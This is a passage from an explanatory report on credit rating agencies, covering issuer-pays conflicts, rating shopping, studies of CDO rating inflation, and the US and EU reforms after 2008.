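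By 2006 nearly half of Moody's revenue came from structured securities, the kind of shift that Mathis and colleagues warn about. They also report that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. This fits their model, but agencies that had honestly become too optimistic about housing would have produced the same pattern. The model also includes only one agency, so it can't show how competition affects ratings.

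The result relies on a scandal in one line of business damaging the others. The legal scholar Hunt, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, doubts that this happens. An agency has no reputation to lose in rating a kind of security it has never rated before, and investors who see it fail on a new product may go on trusting its corporate ratings. Even if some damage spreads, a new market can be large enough to make up for it. Hunt adds that investors may rationally rely on ratings of new products while knowing that some are poor, provided that their average quality is good enough.

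In the example, suppose that a failure in mortgage ratings would destroy only half of the agency's business. If the chance of being caught is still 10 per cent, the expected loss falls from 1.8 to 0.9, so the fee of 1 is now worth taking.

The regulatory licence could have the same effect, because it keeps customers buying ratings from an agency they no longer believe. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley use roughly this argument to defend the issuer-pays model. They argue that reputation keeps ratings sound when investors are free to ignore bad ones, and they blame regulators' reliance on ratings and the growing importance of rules that tie banks' capital to risk. This is the best theoretical defence of issuer payment, because it explains both the agencies' long good record and their later failure. But Cole and Cooley accept that ratings will always give a somewhat distorted picture, because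 an issuer that buys a rating doesn't have to reveal it.

### Honest raters can still produce inflated ratings

If issuers can choose which ratings to publish, published ratings will be too high on average even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's estimate equals the truth plus a random error with standard deviation s, and is as likely to be too harsh as too generous. The issuer asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the highest.

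If an issuer publishes only the most favorable rating it receives, that rating is too harsh only when every agency was too harsh. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, this happens a quarter of the time with two agencies and an eighth of the time with three. On average, the published rating is too favorable by s/√π (about 0.56s) with two agencies and by 3s/(2√π) (about 0.85s) with three.

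The table applies this to a hypothetical $1 billion mortgage pool whose AAA securities actually need a 25 per cent cushion below them. Each agency's estimate of that cushion has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Agencies asked | Chance that the published rating is too generous | Average cushion | Average amount sold as AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0% | $750 million |
| 2 | 75% | 22.7% | $773 million |
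| 3 | 87.5% | 21.6% | $784 million |

With three agencies, the bank sells an extra $34 million of AAA securities on average, and nobody has lied or given in to pressure.

The calculation probably overstates the effect, because the agencies' errors were not independent. They looked at the same loans and had similar histories to learn from. If the correlation between their errors is r, the bias from shopping is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The agencies' shared error remains, but shopping didn't cause it. If all three expected house prices to keep rising, all three would have been too generous, and asking only one of them wouldn't have helped.

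The number of ratings a security needs also matters. Hunt notes that most American bonds carry ratings from two agencies. If an issuer gets ratings from three agencies and drops the lowest, the two it publishes have an average bias of about 0.42s. But a cautious buyer who relies on the lower of those two is using the middle rating of the three, which has no bias.

Issuers had been paying for ratings since about 1970, so a theory of rating inflation has to explain why it got so much worse in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation is that assets became more complex. Honest agencies mostly agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their opinions differ more about a complex asset, so the most favorable one is further from the truth. In the example, asking three agencies gains the issuer $34 million of extra AAA securities when s is 4 points, but only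 about $8 million when s is 1 point, which may not be worth the trouble. Ratings shopping could therefore have been possible for decades without doing much damage until banks began selling securities that were hard to value.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that the agencies report what they believe. This makes their result more worrying, because it doesn't require any misconduct. The emails from Moody's and S&P show that the agencies did not always report what they believed.

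### Could buyers see the shopping?

Shopping misleads only those buyers who fail to allow for it. An investor who knew that a bank had asked three agencies and published the best result could take 0.85s off the rating and be right on average. To do that, the investor would have to know how many agencies the bank had asked and how much their opinions tended to vary. (Someone reading the best of several tests of an AI model would need the same information.)

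Investors in mortgage securities had some of this information. GlobalCapital reported in *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers* that bankers had left Moody's off a handful of CDOs backed mainly by subprime mortgages. Moody's publicly warned investors that its absence did not mean it was unable to rate the deals. Its ratings would have raised the managers' funding costs. An investor who followed the trade press could therefore have treated a missing Moody's rating as a bad sign.

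When a deal had no Moody's rating, investors couldn't tell whether the bank had asked Moody's and disliked the answer or had never asked. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, who said in 2008 that the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". Issuers of ordinary bonds couldn't hide an unfavourable rating as easily. S&P said in 2002 that it rated more than 99 per cent of the debt and preferred stock publicly traded in the United States, so investors would have noticed if its rating was missing.

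### Why a second agency can make things worse

Competition usually punishes a firm that sells a bad product, but according to the McDaniel memo, it penalised quality in some ratings sectors. Banks gave the work to whichever agency would accept the smallest cushion against losses for the highest rating. Issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades, so ratings quality had, in the memo's words, "surprisingly few friends". Moody's relied on rating committees to resist the pressure, but the memo concedes that entire committees and departments could be swayed by market-share targets.

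Bolton and colleagues' model shows how competition between rating agencies can do harm even when the agencies are honest. In the model, half of all investments are good and half are bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good. The issuer sees the agency's rating before deciding whether to publish it, and pays only if it is published. Some investors are sophisticated and allow for everyone's incentives. The rest are trusting, meaning they take a published rating at face value and draw no conclusion from a missing one. Trusting investors need not be foolish, since they might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their bonds perform, or who are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds.

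Suppose each agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Two honest agencies will disagree about 32 per cent of investments. The two reports then cancel out, so the chance that the investment is good is 50 per cent, the same as before the ratings. But the issuer publishes only the good report, and trusting investors conclude that the chance is 80 per cent. With only one agency, the issuer could hide a bad report but would have no good one to publish instead.

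Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest monopoly serves the market better than two honest competitors. The proof requires that a large enough share of investors be trusting and that a second good report add less value than the first. The problem would disappear if all investors were sophisticated, because shopping for ratings would then fool no one, or if issuers had to buy and publish both reports.

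In the model, competition could improve ratings by lowering fees, which gives each agency less to gain from inflating. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates. But competition also makes each agency's future business less valuable, so it has less to lose if it is caught. If the fee in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.5 and V falls from 20 to 10, the agency still inflates whenever the chance of being caught is below 5.6 per cent. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues also find that the temptation and the penalty shrink together, and that monopoly is better than competition.

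That version is very simple. Both agencies always inflate ratings in the second period because they have no future business to protect, whereas a real agency expects to operate for decades. According to the paper, nobody had yet modelled several rating agencies competing over an unlimited period. The result is a good reason to doubt that new entrants will improve ratings, but it does not show that a monopoly would be better in practice. The growth of Fitch provides a more direct test.

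Bolton and colleagues conclude that tranching serves only to deceive trusting investors. In their model, an issuer that gets a bad report can move risk into a junior tranche until the senior one only just earns a good rating. Trusting investors then pay for a typical investment with that rating but get one that barely qualifies. This conclusion goes too far as a judgement of real markets, because the investors in the model are indifferent to risk and so would not pay extra for a safer claim. But it fairly describes what a bank does when it adjusts a deal until it barely passes.

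The same three economists had earlier found that competition makes banks less tempted to oversell when they recommend their own products to customers. Those banks compete for the people who rely on their advice, and honest information helps a bank distinguish its products from its rivals'. Rating agencies, however, compete for issuers, who can buy a second rating or leave out one they dislike.

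## How much of the inflation was due to who paid?

Issuer payment gave rating agencies a reason to inflate ratings. To measure how much inflation it caused, researchers have to compare agencies that earn their money in different ways, or compare how one agency rates its more and less important customers. Most of these studies find that payment raised ratings, but they find only a small effect in ordinary corporate bonds. CDO ratings were inflated much more, and that inflation had several causes that are hard to separate.

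### When S&P began charging companies

The best comparison comes from the 1970s. Moody's started charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors for its corporate ratings until July 1974. (The usual dates for the industry's switch, 1968 to 1970, leave out S&P's later change.) For four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines what happened when S&P switched, using corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

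Before July 1974, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A stronger economy or safer companies can't explain this, because they would have raised Moody's ratings too.

Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

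The main reply is that S&P may have raised its ratings because issuers had begun showing it confidential forecasts, some of them encouraging. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines both agencies' switches to charging issuers and finds that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After an agency switched, its default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of an agency that still charged investors.

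Both findings could be right, because an agency can rank bonds correctly by risk and still rate them too highly. Suppose an agency's AAA, AA and A bonds are meant to default 1, 2 and 4 per cent of the time, but actually default 3, 6 and 12 per cent of the time. The order is right, but every rating is inflated. Similarly, an agency with private information might rank companies better than before and still inflate the ratings of those that pay it. The result on profits is harder to reconcile with inflation alone, and suggests that some of the higher ratings were deserved.

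Private information doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. It may well matter more for weaker companies, whose prospects are less certain, but it is hard to see why it should favour the bonds that brought in the highest fees. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, also found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. Their default rates were no lower than those of the others, although they should have been if the agency had learned good news about these companies over the years. The ratings benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to pressure it.

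S&P's corporate ratings rose by a fifth of a category after it switched to charging issuers in the 1970s. That figure is best read as an upper limit on how much the switch inflated ratings, since some of the rise probably reflected better information.

### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

No large agency changed who paid for its ratings during the mortgage boom, so researchers needed another benchmark. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used the rating model of one of the three big agencies. Using the agency's own data on 916 CDOs it had rated, the paper compared the share of each CDO that the model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

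The agency's model was fairly standard. In a 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation from the same data, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model. The correlation between the agency's model and its actual ratings was only 0.49. The actual AAA share was higher than the model's in 84 per cent of deals, and on average by 12.1 percentage points, or $121 million of extra AAA securities on a $1 billion CDO.

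The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth by this measure, the AAA share was 42.6 per cent under the model, but the agency rated 69.4 per cent as AAA. In the top fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment and rated 85.3 per cent as AAA. The adjustments therefore made CDOs of quite different quality look more alike than they should have.

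Griffin and Tang tested factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced CDO manager or extra insurance, and found that they did not explain the adjustments. If analysts had distrusted the model's extreme results and pulled them all towards the average, they would have raised the AAA share of the deals it treated harshly but also cut the share of those it treated most generously, and the agency did not make such cuts. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later.

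The agency also departed from its published standard for how likely a AAA security could be to default. Of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007, 91.2 per cent met only its standard for AA. Around 1 April 2007, the agency began applying the published AAA standard to most new CDOs. The looser standard had added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. But with both departures removed, the AAA tranches had on average only enough protection for a BBB rating. The draft study valued the difference at about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion for the whole sample.

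This is inflation in the strict sense, because the ratings were better than the agency's own method supported. The study alone can't show that payment was the reason, since issuers paid for all 916 ratings and there was no comparison group. Two related findings point to a commercial motive. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that adjustments were larger when the agency faced more competitive pressure. Other work by Griffin and Tang found that the S&P division that rated new deals, and so could lose them, applied lower standards than the division that monitored existing ones.

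### Better ratings for bigger customers

If payment distorts ratings, customers who bring an agency more business should get better ratings from it. Efing and Hau tested this in *Structured debt ratings* (2015), using mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities issued between 1999 and 2011.

Efing and Hau compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same issuer. Comparing big banks with small ones would have proved little, because big banks differ in many ways that might justify better ratings. Over the period, Bank of America brought S&P 76 per cent more business than it brought Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland brought the two agencies about the same amount. If ratings depended only on risk, S&P should not have rated Bank of America's deals more favourably, relative to other issuers' deals, than Fitch did.

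To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest investors typically demanded for that rating, then averaged these figures, weighted by tranche size. A BBB tranche counted for about 78 basis points more than a AAA one, so a deal that was 90 per cent AAA and 10 per cent BBB would score about 7.8. A lower score means better ratings. They then controlled for the share of loans that were at least 90 days overdue nine months after the sale, and for cash reserves, guarantees and other protections.

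The final sample paired 672 deals with the agencies that rated them, giving 1,404 pairs. An issuer that brought an agency about four times as much business (one standard deviation more) received a score 41 per cent better, or 4 basis points on an average of 10. The 41 per cent figure is an unconverted logarithmic estimate, and an exact conversion gives about 35 per cent. All three agencies favoured their larger customers. The effect was stronger for deals with many tranches and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

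Issuers might also bring more deals to whichever agency already rates their deals generously, so the link between business and good ratings could come from shopping by issuers rather than favours from agencies. But both explanations depend on the issuer's freedom to choose and pay the agency. A bigger limitation is that 620 of the 672 deals were European, while the worst failures were in American mortgage securities. The study also measures only differences between customers, so it would not have detected inflation that raised everyone's ratings equally.

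According to Efing and Hau's summary, He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities sold by issuers with a large market share. This suggests that at least some buyers suspected these issuers of getting favourable ratings and did not fully trust those ratings.

*Do Rating Agencies Benefit* finds that Moody's and Fitch collected larger fees and gained market share after a recalibration gave their clients better ratings and lower borrowing costs. S&P also gave staff who managed client relationships a formal role in discussions of rating criteria. According to a 2004 memo quoted in the US Justice Department's later lawsuit against the agency, these staff should be "consulted for client information and feedback".

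Comparisons across markets are also consistent with issuer payments inflating ratings. *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 that linked the performance of each class of securities to the revenue it brought in. Structured securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they defaulted much more often than other securities with comparable ratings. They were also newer and harder to assess, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of revenue.

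### What happened when rivals arrived

Fitch and Egan-Jones both became more serious competitors to the older agencies around 2000, but issuers paid Fitch while investors paid Egan-Jones. If who pays matters, the two should have had different effects on the older agencies' ratings.

Fitch was about as old as its rivals but much smaller until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it began buying other agencies. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17 per cent in the late 1990s to 42 per cent in the early 2000s, while in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

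Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default, including at the line between investment and speculative grade, the most important on the scale. Companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

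Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict anyway, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. They also repeated their tests using a forecast of Fitch's growth based only on its 1995 market share, because ratings a decade later could not have affected that share.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controls for unobserved differences between industries and finds no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition from Fitch inflated corporate ratings is therefore in doubt. Standards for corporate ratings were also getting stricter overall. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* finds that from 2002 to 2007 they tightened by 1.3 notches for investment-grade companies. (A notch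 is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A−.) So even if Becker and Milbourn are right, competition may only have made standards tighten less in some industries than in others.

The entry of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. After coverage began, S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely and its rating changes carried more information.

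S&P may have taken more care once a rival that took no fees from issuers could expose its errors. It may also have become more accurate partly because it had more information. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that a company's managers voluntarily disclose more bad news once Egan-Jones covers the company. Under either explanation, S&P's ratings became more accurate when an investor-paid agency covered the same companies, even though issuers still paid S&P.

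### The case for issuer payment

Defenders of issuer payment say that charging investors also creates conflicts. Investors who pay for ratings often already have a position in the bonds being rated. An investor with a long position owns the bond and gains if its price rises, while one with a short position gains if the price falls, so neither necessarily wants an accurate rating.

In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones over false statements in its application to become an NRSRO. Among other things, the firm had said it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that staff knew some clients' positions. Someone passed this information to Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst, at least three times.

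Tang, Peytcheva and Li ran an experiment to test whether knowing a client's position would affect ratings. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit model for two companies and asked them to choose ratings. They told some students that an important client of the agency was long, and others that it was short. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short, though the bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors who might notice. The experiment shows that the temptation exists, but it doesn't reliably show how strong it is in a real agency, because the students had no careers or reputations at stake.

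The best argument for issuer payment is how the ratings have performed. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared corporate ratings from the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with those from three issuer-paid agencies and concluded that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and either similarly or less accurate.

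Klement, in *Are issuer paid ratings really better*, explains the comparison with S&P in terms of hits and false alarms. An agency can catch more defaults by giving more companies bad ratings, but it will also warn about many companies that survive. At any given rate of false alarms, S&P caught more of the bonds that later defaulted, over both one and three years.

S&P and Fitch differed from each other even though issuers paid both, which suggests that an agency's skill and standards can matter more than who pays it. Comparing S&P with Egan-Jones doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, because Egan-Jones is a much smaller firm. S&P also competes with Egan-Jones, and if Xia is right, that competition makes S&P's ratings more accurate.

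Earlier studies found more in favor of investor payment. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers, and found Rapid Ratings timelier and more accurate, according to Efing and Hau. But timelier ratings can be less stable. Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones, which is also paid by investors, changed its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies and made fewer sudden large downgrades, though it was more likely to reverse itself.

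*Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a page published by Egan-Jones, which has an obvious interest in the results, reproduces the abstract of a study of when S&P's ratings were higher than Egan-Jones's. S&P's rating was more likely to be higher when a company had more short-term debt, had recently appointed a chief executive or finance chief, or had gone to S&P for fewer of its past bond issues. The study treats these as cases in which S&P's conflict of interest was particularly severe. S&P could therefore be stricter than Egan-Jones on average and still be lenient with customers it especially wanted to win.

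The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) extends the defence to structured securities. It argues that issuer payment produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that even among RMBS and CDOs, better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. The ratings therefore ranked risk in the right order, but they could still all have been too high.

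The defence of the issuer-pays model is strong for corporate bonds. Issuers had been paying for decades when agencies tightened their corporate standards after 2002. The tightening began around the time of the big accounting scandals, when regulators and investors were watching closely. The most recent comparison also shows no general advantage to having investors pay. For structured securities, the defence depends on other explanations of why the ratings failed.

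### Rules that rewarded the label

One such explanation blames regulation, the subject of Partnoy's 2009 paper *Overdependence on Credit Rating Agencies Was a Primary Cause of the Crisis*. At least 44 SEC rules used ratings by June 2008, and ratings also determined how much capital many institutions had to hold.

American life insurers, for example, had to hold capital worth between 0.4 per cent and 30 per cent of a security's value, depending on its rating. For $100 million of securities, that meant between $400,000 and $30 million. Suppose an insurer can buy either of two AAA securities, one of which pays more interest because investors think it is riskier. Both require the same capital, so an insurer that cares mainly about this year's income will buy the riskier one. It has no reason to complain that the rating is too generous, because an accurate rating would require it to hold millions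 more in capital.

Some investors wanted high yields with AAA labels, and banks and rating agencies supplied them. The theory of Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), as Efing and Hau describe it, predicts inflated ratings where rules reward a high rating and the security is hard to assess. Complexity makes it expensive for an agency to find out how risky a security is, and makes it harder for regulators to catch an agency that hasn't tried. This would explain why ratings failed much more for CDOs than for corporate bonds, although issuers paid for both.

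If this theory is right, changing who pays would not solve the problem, because investors who want lenient ratings can also put pressure on an agency. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered higher yields, even though a high yield normally means investors see more risk. Fazeli concludes that an investor-paid agency can serve clients who want to earn more without holding more capital.

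Regulation can't be the only thing that gives ratings their influence. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) argue that modern data can't separate the effect of a rating's information from the effect of its official uses, so they studied John Moody's first railway bond ratings, from 1909, which had no regulatory force. They found that when Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, so investors were evidently using the ratings as information.

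The regulatory explanation also doesn't explain why banks that brought an agency more business got better ratings. The rules gave everyone a reason to want AAA ratings, but a AAA rating lowers the capital an insurer must hold by the same amount whether the bank that sold the security is the agency's biggest customer or its smallest.

### Models that were simply wrong

Some of the failure would have happened even if the agencies had followed their methods faithfully. Luo and Tang, of the University of Hong Kong, estimated the effect of using a better model, a "frailty" model, which allows for a hidden factor that can make many borrowers more likely to default at once. With adequate historical data, it would have reduced the amount of AAA-rated CDO securities by 12 per cent on average. It also helped predict which AAA tranches the agencies would later downgrade.

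This effect is about as large as the one Griffin and Tang found, but they measured how far an agency strayed from its own model, while Luo and Tang measured how much a model could be wrong for lack of data. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis using hand-collected data on 735 CDOs, likewise blames agencies for relying too heavily on computer models with imprecise inputs. It traces most of the losses to poor home loans made in 2006 and 2007. Its criticism of the models is in some tension with Griffin and Tang's finding that the model was more accurate than the agency's actual ratings, but both can be true, because an agency can have a bad model and then make its results worse by adjusting them.

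stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* offers an unusual test. Between July 2007 and June 2009, banks issued practically no new subprime securities or CDOs built on them, so S&P had no new fees to win by being lenient. It was also under intense public scrutiny. Yet many of its ratings on existing securities remained too high. The article concludes that taking away the incentive to inflate ratings doesn't give an agency the ability to produce accurate ones.

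That conclusion is sound, but the test doesn't fully separate the effect of fees from other causes. S&P may have hesitated to admit its earlier mistakes for other reasons, including the risk of lawsuits. Its monitoring group was also short of staff and models in 2007 because of decisions S&P made while the fees were still coming in.

### How far payment explains the failure

Payment is the best explanation for why ratings differed between customers. A bad model or a generous regulation should affect all of an agency's customers alike, but Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Payment is also the best explanation for the rise in S&P's corporate ratings in 1974, because the other agency's ratings did not rise.

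These effects are far smaller than the inflation of CDO ratings. S&P's switch to charging companies raised its ratings by at most a fifth of a category on average, while the AAA tranches Griffin and Tang studied had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three categories lower. The payment model was the same in 2006 as in 1976, so something else must explain the difference. Securities had become more complex, a few banks controlled most of the business, and demand for AAA labels had grown. Any of these changes could have made the same conflict more damaging.

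The causes of the inflation depended on one another, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages. A bank had less reason to press for a AAA rating if no rule or investor rewarded it, and an investor who wanted a AAA label with a high yield still needed an agency willing to supply it. If Frank Raiter was right that S&P's managers would not spend money on a better model when they already had nearly the whole market, then weak models were also partly a result of who paid.

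Agencies could have stopped some of the inflation without changing who paid them. The agency in Griffin and Tang's sample began applying its published AAA standard to most new CDOs in April 2007, while issuers were still paying for every rating.

Issuer payment explains least well the errors that nobody at the agencies knew about. Griffin and Tang measured inflation against the agency's own model, including its assumed correlation. S&P's assumed correlation for mortgage securities was far too low, as Richard Gugliada acknowledged. An agency that used that figure in good faith and followed its model exactly would have shown no inflation by their measure, but many of its AAA ratings would still have failed.

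## What did the reforms after 2008 change?

After the crisis, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union left the issuer-pays model in place but set up permanent supervisors for the agencies, tried to keep sales staff away from ratings, and made agencies publish how their past ratings had performed. U.S. lawmakers also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. Issuers still choose and pay the agency for most ratings, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earn more than 90% of the industry's revenue in each market.

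### A law that arrived just before the crash

The American reforms began with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. Congress was worried mainly about a lack of competition. For thirty years the SEC had designated NRSROs by writing letters to individual firms, and newcomers found it hard to get in. The Act replaced the letters with a registration process that required applicants to disclose their methods, their conflicts of interest and their ratings' past performance. It also let the SEC inspect agencies once they had registered. The SEC granted the first registrations in 2007, too late to affect the ratings issued during the boom.

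The Act also forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. Examiners can check whether an agency follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are sound. The SEC (2025) wrote in an annual staff report that registration is not a "seal of approval". Later reforms kept this limit, so an examiner today could object if S&P departed from its published criteria to please a bank, but not if it used a correlation assumption as poor as the one it used for mortgage securities.

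### Supervision, sales staff and disclosure

Before the crisis, nobody inspected the agencies regularly. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. The office must examine every NRSRO at least once a year and publish a summary of its findings. The examiners look at eight subjects, including conflicts of interest, internal controls, complaints, and whether the agency follows its own methods.

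Dodd-Frank also addressed the commercial pressure on analysts. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2014, an agency may not issue a rating if someone who sells or markets its services helped to determine it. Another rule covers the kind of adjustment that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings. If an agency gives an asset-backed security a materially different rating from the one its main model implies, it must record the reason. The agency can still make the adjustment, but an examiner can check the recorded reason.

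The SEC bans some conflicts outright, such as an analyst rating a company whose shares the analyst owns. It allows issuers to pay for ratings as long as the agency discloses the conflict and has procedures for managing it. An agency also may not issue ratings for a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year. This limit would have done little during the mortgage boom, because even the banks that dominated subprime deals brought in less than that on average. It affects small agencies more, and the SEC once gave Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), founded in 2010, a temporary exemption.

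Agencies must now publish standardized performance statistics, rating histories, descriptions of their methods and notices of significant errors. With each rating, they must also disclose how sensitive it is to their assumptions. In 2007, Fitch disclosed this only when an investor asked. Past performance statistics are less useful for a new kind of security, because investors may have to wait years for enough defaults to judge its ratings.

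### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank was aimed at the regulatory licence. It required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its rules with another standard of creditworthiness. At the end of 2013 the SEC removed ratings from its net capital rule, where the NRSRO label had begun in 1975. A broker-dealer can now qualify for the smaller haircut on a bond by using its own written procedures to show that the bond carries minimal credit risk.

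This weakens the issuer's reason to buy a rating, but it also lets a firm judge the risk of its own holdings, which is another conflict of interest. Section 939A also applies only to federal rules. State regulators, who supervise American insurers, still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. Many pension funds and fund managers have investment guidelines that name the big three agencies, and some bond indices admit only securities with ratings from particular agencies, according to the SEC's staff. An issuer that wants those buyers needs those ratings even if no law requires them.

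### Showing the deal to rival agencies

During the boom, only an agency that a bank had approached could see the details of a mortgage deal, so nobody else could challenge its rating. The SEC tried to fix this by amending Rule 17g-5 in late 2009, several months before Dodd-Frank. A bank that gives information about a structured security to the agency it has hired must also post that information on a password-protected website. Other NRSROs can then use it to publish unsolicited ratings. To stop agencies from browsing without rating anything, the rule says that an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

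Agencies have made little use of the rule, which gave them the information to expose a competitor's inflated rating but no incentive to do it. Rating a deal costs the same whether or not anyone pays for it, and an agency that publishes a harsh unpaid rating may annoy a bank that could have hired it for the next deal.

### Europe's version

The European Union had relied largely on a voluntary code for rating agencies. A 2009 regulation made registration compulsory, and in 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over supervision from national regulators. ESMA can inspect and fine agencies.

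European lawmakers also worried that agencies grew too close to the issuers that kept hiring them. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that issuers should have to change agencies regularly, but the law passed in 2013 requires this only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other structured securities, as most mortgage CDOs were. An agency can generally rate these from the same originator for no more than four years. The market for them had already shrunk drastically, and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019, so rotation has never had a real test.

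Issuers of structured securities in the EU must hire at least two agencies. This gives buyers who rely on the lower rating some protection against rating shopping. Any issuer planning to hire two or more agencies must also consider an agency with less than a tenth of the market. According to ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025), an issuer that decides against a small agency only has to document the decision.

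### Who rates bonds now

The rule on small agencies has not reduced the dominance of the large ones. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) found that the three largest had kept more than 90 per cent of the market for years despite the EU's efforts. S&P's share has since risen from 47.8 to 50.4 per cent in a single year. The table combines ESMA's figures, based on revenue in 2024, with the SEC's counts of ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. DBRS is a medium-sized agency owned by the investment research company Morningstar.

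| Agency | All US ratings | US asset-backed ratings | EU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 50.0% | 20.2% | 50.4% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| DBRS | 3.0% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| KBRA | 1.4% | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| All others | 1.4% | less than 0.1% | 5.2% |

The big three had 98.8 per cent of all American ratings in 2007 and 94.2 per cent at the end of 2023. Government bonds make up three-quarters of the total and hide most of the change. Without them, the big three's share is about 79 per cent. Part of DBRS's share of asset-backed ratings comes from a decision in 2023 to move some of its ratings into that category, but its growth is real. In the first half of 2024, DBRS rated 46 per cent of new American mortgage securities by value and KBRA rated 42.5 per cent, while S&P rated 15 per cent and Moody's 13 per cent. (These shares add up to more than 100 per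 cent because most deals have several ratings.)

New competitors have therefore done best in structured securities, where shopping for ratings is easiest. An established agency may loosen its standards to keep its place there, as S&P's record since Dodd-Frank in commercial mortgage securities suggests. These securities are backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. In 2011 S&P rated six deals using a looser method than the one it had described to investors. It settled with the SEC in January 2015, agreeing to pay more than $58 million and to stay out of the main part of that market for a year. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, found that after S&P lost business in these securities, it gave more generous ratings than its competitors and won business back.

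### Did ratings become more accurate?

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), the best-known test of the act, had discouraging results. It compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010. Ratings were lower afterwards, even allowing for the condition of the companies and the economy. The agencies also gave more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Investors reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades had become less informative.

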